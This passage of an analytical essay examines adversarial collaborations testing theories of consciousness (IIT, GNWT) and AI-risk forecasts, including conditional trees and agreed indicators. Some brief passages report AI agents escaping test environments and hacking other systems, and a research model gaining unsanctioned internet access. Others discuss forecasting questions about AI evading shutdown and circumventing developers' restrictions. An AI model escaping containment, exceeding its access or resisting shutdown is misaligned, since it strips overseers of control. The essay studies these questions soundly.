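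Dehaene's explanation has already passed one such test. If the workspace handles one thing at a time, an image that occupies it should delay people's responses to a sound. His explanation predicts this delay when an image appears but not when it disappears. Dehaene describes an experiment, run with members of the Cogitate team, that found a large delay when images appeared, even if they required no response, and a very small one when they disappeared. This supports the claim that images occupy the workspace only briefly. An IIT supporter can accept that and still insist that people went on seeing the face after it had left the workspace. The experiment measures how long a central bottleneck is busy, and the two camps disagree about whether that is the same thing as conscious experience.

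*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out new pass criteria for the next test, which will use monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include proponents of both theories. Probes will record individual neurons, so a failed prediction should be harder to blame on the instruments. IIT's proponents have kept the prediction that failed. To pass, IIT needs strong evidence of synchrony within sensory areas for as long as the stimulus lasts and, in monkeys, between higher and lower sensory areas. Keeping the prediction is legitimate by Lakatos's standard, because the objection to the earlier electrodes has led to a test with better ones.

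GNWT's record in the protocol is more mixed. Ignition at the end of a stimulus is now only a "weak theoretical commitment", and the theory can pass without it. The 2023 plan allowed the workspace to fall silent while an image stayed on screen. Gibbons and colleagues, however, say GNWT predicts active, sustained maintenance for as long as the animal is conscious of the stimulus. That is a bold new prediction, but GNWT's pass criteria don't include it.

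However, GNWT faces a new and riskier test. The researchers will disrupt prefrontal cortex, with electrical stimulation in monkeys and with light in mice, and try to decode information from areas further back in the brain. GNWT passes if the content they can decode from parietal cortex changes in monkeys and declines in mice. IIT passes if they can still decode the content from parietal or sensory areas at better than chance. Both theories could pass if, in a hypothetical case, disruption cut accuracy from 90% to 70% where guessing would score 50%.

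### Is integrated information theory science?

The Cogitate team first announced results in June 2023, and some press coverage presented IIT as a leading theory with experimental support. That September, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected that the experiments had tested claims about brain areas rather than the theory's core claims. In 2025 many of the same critics argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that these core claims are untestable even in principle.

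One argument for this view compares two artificial networks. A recurrent network, in which signals loop back, can have a high phi, while a feedforward network, in which signals travel only one way, has a phi of zero. For any recurrent network, there can be a feedforward one that gives the same output for every input. According to IIT, the first would be conscious and the second would not, even though they would behave identically, including in what they reported about their experience. Since experimenters rely on reports and behaviour to judge whether something is conscious, it is hard to see what evidence could show that IIT was wrong about either network.

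IIT's supporters replied in the same journal that the critics take for granted that consciousness is a kind of information processing. IIT's method is instead to start from features that every experience has, such as its unity, and ask what a physical system must be like to account for them. Its supporters say that scientists can test the resulting account in healthy adult humans, whose reports are trustworthy, and then extend it to harder cases. They cite evidence that interactions within the cortex break down in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, as the theory leads them to expect.

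That answers the objection that IIT makes no testable predictions, but not the objection that the tests don't reach its core. Nobody can currently compute phi for a human brain, but Ferrante and colleagues say the core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that theorists on both sides could respond to bad results by changing the proposed brain areas and keeping the core. Anyone who calls IIT pseudoscience for this reason alone should have doubts about GNWT too. The two networks are a more specific problem for IIT because they differ in the property that it identifies with consciousness.

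### How a shared test drifts from the main claim

INTREPID, another of the Templeton-funded collaborations, compares IIT with two other theories. According to one, which is based on active inference, the contents of consciousness change only when we actively sample the world by moving our eyes or shifting our attention. The obvious test is to stop all active sampling and see whether experience still changes, but *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* concedes that this may be impossible without making the person unconscious, because so many kinds of mental activity count as active inference under the theory.

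The researchers therefore test a weaker consequence of the theory. In motion-induced blindness, a stationary spot vanishes from awareness while a pattern moves around it. In one condition, participants move their eyes to where the spot was. In the other, they keep their eyes still and the display moves instead, giving the retina the same input. The theory predicts that the spot will reappear sooner when people move their eyes.

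The experiment is well controlled, but it now tests whether eye movements speed up a change in awareness, not whether active inference is necessary for one. The rival theories predict either the same effect or none, so the result could seriously weaken only active inference. To compensate, the collaboration includes experiments centred on the other theories and asks observers not to judge until it can combine all the results, weighted by how confident each theorist was.

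Even a central prediction may belong to more than one theory. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of such tests, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) argue that failure in an adversarial test counts against a class of predictions rather than a theory. Some higher-order theories, which hold that a state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in it, also place visual content in prefrontal cortex, so Cogitate's results for that region count against them as well. Recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback loops within sensory areas, shares IIT's prediction about the back of the cortex, so IIT's success supports it too.

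### Why a clean result in brains would leave machines open

If GNWT had passed every test, we would know that conscious perception in humans goes with ignition in prefrontal cortex. To apply that finding to a language model, which has no prefrontal cortex, we would have to know why ignition matters. It might matter because of the computation it carries out, which a machine could copy, or it might matter only when living neurons carry out that computation. The Cogitate researchers varied the images, their duration and the task, but every participant had a human brain, so their data fit both views equally well.

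Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop GNWT, take the first view. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had developed something like a global workspace in training. They had looked for internal representations that the model could put into words. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that these representations account for less than 10% of the variation in activity at any layer, but that the model uses them widely for flexible reasoning. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but it continued writing in Spanish. People likewise perform routine skills without awareness, while their reports depend on what they are conscious of.

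Dehaene and Naccache think that whether a machine can process information consciously depends little on its physical implementation. They urge caution about Claude, however, because it has no body, no lasting memory of particular events and almost no activity of its own between inputs. They also expect some critics to argue that if Claude has a global workspace and obviously feels nothing, then GNWT is false. They answer that the supposed extra ingredient, what it feels like to be in a state, will stop seeming mysterious once science has explained the processing in enough detail. Measuring Claude's workspace cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree only about whether having a workspace is enough for consciousness.

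IIT implies the opposite about the same model. Language models of this type are feedforward, so their integrated information is zero and, according to IIT, they are not conscious, whatever they compute. Confirming all of IIT's predictions in the Cogitate trial would not have established this either. Sustained synchrony at the back of the human cortex would have supported IIT's account of the brain, but a critic could still have accepted that consciousness is located there and rejected the claim that it is a physical cause-and-effect structure.

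### An argument from testability

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks there is a way around the stalemate. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), he argues that no acceptable theory could count today's language models as conscious, whichever theory turns out to be right.

To test a theory of consciousness, scientists compare what it predicts from a system's inner workings with what they infer from the system's reports and behaviour. If a language model were replaced with a giant lookup table that lists the same output for every possible input, its behaviour would stay the same, and so would everything scientists could infer from it. If the theory credits the model with consciousness because of its inner workings, its prediction changes but the evidence does not, which Hoel counts as a refutation. If the theory relies only on inputs and outputs, its prediction always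 matches the evidence, so no experiment could refute it. Hoel concludes that any theory on which language models are conscious is either false or unfalsifiable.

The disproof may not apply to human brains, because they learn continually. A fixed table can't replace a system that changes with each experience, so a theory that ties consciousness to learning could be testable in humans. Hoel accepts that the disproof might no longer apply to language models if they learned in the same way.

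Critics have attacked several steps of the proof. The blogger jacktlab objects in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* that it assumes two serious positions are false: illusionism, which treats consciousness as a kind of illusion, and interactionist dualism, on which a non-physical mind affects the brain. The objection from illusionism has limited force, since someone who thinks consciousness is an illusion is unlikely to think chatbots really have it. Another blogger, julianrdcosta, argues in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* that nobody could ever build the lookup table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments and inputs only 100 fragments long, it would need 10^500 entries, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Hoel only needs the table to be possible in principle, but it is odd for a refutation to rest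 on an experiment that no one could perform.

The step from "untestable" to "false" is harder to defend. Hoel openly assumes that an informative scientific theory of consciousness exists, and grants that without this assumption he can conclude only that no such theory is available for language models. In that case, the two sides of a dispute over whether a chatbot is conscious could not design a test that could count against either side, even though the chatbot might be conscious.

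## Conditional forecasts, agreed indicators and other proposed fixes

For an adversarial collaboration to be useful, the opponents must predict different results and agree in advance on what those results would mean. The result must also arrive in time and bear on the main claim. The trials on AI risk and on consciousness each failed to meet at least one of these conditions. Researchers have proposed several fixes, but each still leaves at least one condition unmet.

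### Trees of linked questions

Participants in the 2023 AI risk trial were asked how a single event would change their estimates, but people who worry about AI usually have a sequence of events in mind. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to write down such sequences. A forecaster first gives a probability for the ultimate question, here whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They then name an event that could happen by, say, 2030 and would change this probability, estimate how likely the event is, and give a new probability of extinction if it happens. They can then add a second event, by 2050, whose probability depends on the first. Each path through the resulting tree ends with its own probability of extinction.

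The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters, and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters then rated a selection of the questions. Those resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from public forecasting platforms. This baseline was low, since the best of the popular questions provided only 0.28% of the information an oracle would.

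The project also found an indicator that both camps considered informative: whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for example by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Among the 2030 questions, it ranked first with both the sceptical superforecasters and a group of concerned experts. A "yes" would multiply the superforecasters' estimates by 13.4 on average and the experts' by 1.9. Applying these factors to each group's average estimate would raise the superforecasters' from 0.25% to about 3.4% and the experts' from 16.8% to about 32%. The experts' figure would then be about ten times the superforecasters' instead of 67 times, but the gap would grow from about 17 to 29 percentage points. These numbers are fragile because only four to six experts answered each question, and one respondent's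 strong opinion helped this question rank first.

Trees mainly help people agree in advance on what an event would mean, because each person states in numbers how it would change their estimate. They can also show where two people disagree. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, suggests taking someone else's tree and filling in one's own probabilities.

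But each added yes-or-no question doubles the number of combinations in a tree, so four questions have 16 combinations of answers and ten have 1,024. McCaslin and colleagues asked about all 16 combinations for four leading questions, but they asked only the superforecasters. The 2023 trial didn't ask about combinations, so neither project can show whether several surprises together would bring the camps closer.

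Only forecasts for the branch that occurs can be scored. If AI systems don't shut people out of elections by 2030, nobody will learn whether the estimates for a world in which they did were any good. Even on the branch that occurs, the estimates of extinction can't be scored until 2100. Anyone can now forecast four of the indicators in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series that closes in July of that year.

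In 2030 researchers could at least check whether people change their minds as they said they would. The 2023 trial gives some reason to doubt that they will. Rosenberg and colleagues note that concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the trial because politicians had begun taking notice. Answers also depended on how long people thought. Concerned participants' median probability of catastrophe, if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour. The one-hour median was lower than their median if the disasters didn't happen, and individual one-hour answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

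### When a remedy is also a warning

Suppose the US government adopts strict AI rules by 2030. The rules might make AI safer, but legislators might have passed them only because AI already looked dangerous. So someone could become more worried on hearing the news without thinking the rules do any harm.

Participants in the 2023 trial estimated the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". They could consider only the event's own effect, with everything else held equal, or account for everything the event would reveal about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants did the latter. The estimates are therefore weak evidence of whether participants thought an event would be good or bad in itself.

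An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI looks dangerous by 2030. If it does, there is an 80% chance that legislators pass a rule that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20%. If AI looks safe, there is a 10% chance that they pass the rule, which then cuts the risk from 2% to 1%.

P(looks dangerous if rule) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.774

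P(catastrophe if rule) = 0.774 × 20% + 0.226 × 1% = 15.7%

P(catastrophe if no rule) = 0.087 × 40% + 0.913 × 2% = 5.3%

The rule halves the risk in both cases, yet a forecaster with these beliefs should think catastrophe three times as likely if it passes.

A tree can separate the two effects by placing the warning signs before the rule. Readers can then compare 20% with 40% on the branch where AI looks dangerous. This works only if the tree includes everything that influences both the legislators and the risk. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, or ask interviewees whether they were, so policymakers can't use these trees to determine what a law would achieve.

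### Exact wording and a named judge

Two forecasters may also imagine different events that would resolve a question as "yes". If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic imagines behaviour that only technically meets the definition. They will give different conditional estimates even if they would react identically to the same real event. Opponents can reduce this problem by agreeing on exact wording and on a judge.

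The 2023 questions are now nearly halfway to their deadline, and at least one seems to have its answer. It asked whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. Researchers at Open Philanthropy would judge whether prompts to an AI system had yielded the key pieces of the solution. *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (Live Science, 2026) reports that in September 2026 about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. These results appear to satisfy the question's wording, but the formal decision still rests with the Open Philanthropy researchers. They might have to consider the mathematician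 Tristan Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

This event has happened well before the deadline, although the median sceptic had given it a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. By both groups' own figures, it should barely affect the dispute. The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% if the event happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't.

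The question about autonomous replication, resource acquisition and evasion of shutdown would matter more. For it to resolve positively, METR or a similar project has to find that models have all three abilities in real conditions or a close simulation. If evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. These incidents are clearly relevant, but they don't resolve the question because no evaluator has concluded from them that models have all three abilities.

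Another question, which has no judge, is whether developers will try to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it shows "power-seeking behavior", which includes hacking and circumventing its developers' restrictions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. A worried person might count this as a "yes", but a sceptic might reply that the model was not seeking power, or that pausing work on a model isn't an attempt to disable it.

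Both sides also have to trust the judge. The concerned team was to choose the experts who would decide whether anyone had found a theoretical solution to alignment, and a "yes" would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate. For the regulation question, the organisers planned a panel with equal numbers of nominees from each side.

### Does accuracy about 2025 earn trust about 2100?

Even if near-term events provide little evidence about 2100, forecasters' accuracy in predicting them might show whose judgement to trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute hoped to study this link with its 2022 tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

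The rough tie between experts and superforecasters on those questions gives little reason to trust either group more than the other. Both were far too cautious on one prominent question, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts forecast 2030 and the superforecasters 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts came closer, but predicting AI progress is a different skill from predicting what AI will do to people. In the 2023 trial, the sceptics gave the higher probability to a mathematical breakthrough.

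A survey after the tournament supports the same conclusion. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI able to substitute fully for human labour) would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Agreement that the technology would arrive by 2070 would therefore have reduced the ratio between the two medians only from about nine to six.

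The absence of a catastrophe also cannot show who was right. In the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction by AI before 2030 at 0.0001% and experts put it at 0.02%. Humanity's survival to 2030 would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.0002.

Instead of waiting for outcomes, the organisers also tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will forecast. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100. The median was 0.24% for the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people, and 3% for experts overall. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. Their scores may therefore reflect familiarity with each other's views more than skill at predicting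 events.

Most research on forecasting skill concerns questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite evidence that experts can beat simple extrapolation on some questions over 25 years, but their forecasts are much less accurate than over short periods. A good forecasting record for 2025 is therefore a much stronger reason to trust someone's next forecast of AI progress than their estimate for 2100.

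### Publishing the common ground

Opponents can also write down what they agree on. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. The same month, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would transform society gradually, as electricity did. That July, members of both camps spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. In November, people from both writing teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, based on a first draft by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini.

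They agreed that AI would soon match experts on most existing benchmarks but might still be unable to book flights reliably in 2029. They also thought that "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything people can do, would probably not arrive before 2029. This agreement is a poor start for an adversarial collaboration, because near-term predictions that both sides share can't test which side is right.

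The statement names observations that would count against the normal-technology view. The view would fail if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would make the view's failure more likely. The statement names no such observations for the *AI 2027* side, whose members' median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. Both sides promised to develop measures that would distinguish the two futures early.

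A year later, the two sides agree on less. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The joint statement had also predicted that in early 2029 AIs would still be unable to "independently discover new science", which is hard to reconcile with the Navier–Stokes result. Both sides made that prediction, but the *AI 2027* side had agreed to the slower timeline "only barely", so the failure counts somewhat more against the other side.

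Even recursive self-improvement is a poor test without a threshold, because each side could cite the same company as evidence. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The next month, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

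### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on probability

The joint statement achieved more on policy. Both sides supported independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, and opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure. They also agreed that governments should watch for rapid AI progress in secret.

A simple calculation explains how this is possible. If a measure costs c and would cut the probability p of a catastrophe by a fraction r, and the catastrophe would do harm H, the measure is worthwhile when:

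p > c / (r × H)

If a measure cuts the risk by a tenth and costs a hundred-thousandth as much as the catastrophe, it is worth its cost when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.01%. The median sceptic and the median concerned participant in the 2023 trial should therefore both support it. If it costs a thousandth as much, the threshold is 1% and only the median concerned participant should support it. Hadshar reports that in the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity.

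This approach avoids the problem of evidence that arrives too late, because nobody has to wait for a result. But it works best for measures that require little sacrifice. The probabilities matter again once someone proposes a major sacrifice, such as halting AI development.

### Separating the evidence for from the evidence against

A single probability can also hide what people disagree about. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the CSET paper that compares AI risk to a partly hidden die, proposes asking experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. Whatever remains is ignorance, and the three numbers add up to one. The probability is the evidence for, divided by the evidence for and against combined. Lohn shows how the two groups in the 2023 trial could, in principle, agree completely about the case for catastrophe:

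| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

If these were the real figures, the groups should stop arguing about how AI could kill everyone and examine the reasons for thinking it won't. Nobody asked the real groups, but Lohn suspects that they also differ on the evidence for catastrophe.

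The method's results depend on the rule used to combine experts' views. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain there will be none, while another is 20% and 80% certain. One standard rule combines their views into a 4.2% belief in catastrophe with no ignorance, and another into a 3% belief with 29% ignorance. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming, and accepts that using the new numbers is still an attempt to quantify the unknowable. The method may also make experts less accountable, since someone who reports 99.8% ignorance has committed to very little. Opponents could use it to find where their predictions might differ, but they would still need something to test.

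### Indicators of consciousness

For AI consciousness, the nearest equivalent of an agreed indicator is the checklist in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), which derives 14 indicators from several scientific theories. One indicator from global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) is a workspace with limited capacity. Indicators from other theories include feedback loops and the ability to tell reliable perceptions from noise. The paper concludes that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators.

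Researchers can look for these features now, so the evidence need not arrive too late. Butlin and colleagues also recommend examining how a system processes information rather than relying on what it says about itself. Language models learn from human writing about experience, so they can talk convincingly about pain or joy whether or not they feel anything. The checklist makes such imitation less of a problem, but the evidence linking these kinds of information processing to consciousness comes from studies of humans that relied on people's reports.

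A more basic objection is that the checklist assumes what is in dispute. It rests on the working assumption that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, and it leaves out IIT because IIT rejects this. A supporter of IIT could agree that a machine has every feature on the list and still deny that it is conscious.

In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin and colleagues reply that the indicators are meant to inform people's degrees of belief, and that how far someone moves should depend on their confidence in the underlying theories. This is reasonable, but it doesn't ensure that opponents will converge. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance to the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, another gives it 5%, and both think a machine can't be conscious if that view is false. Assuming the view is true, both would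 give a 90% chance of consciousness to a system with every indicator and 5% to a system with none. Their overall estimates would then be 3% and 0.25% for a system with no indicators, and 54% and 4.5% for a system with all of them, so the more indicators a system had, the further apart their estimates would be.
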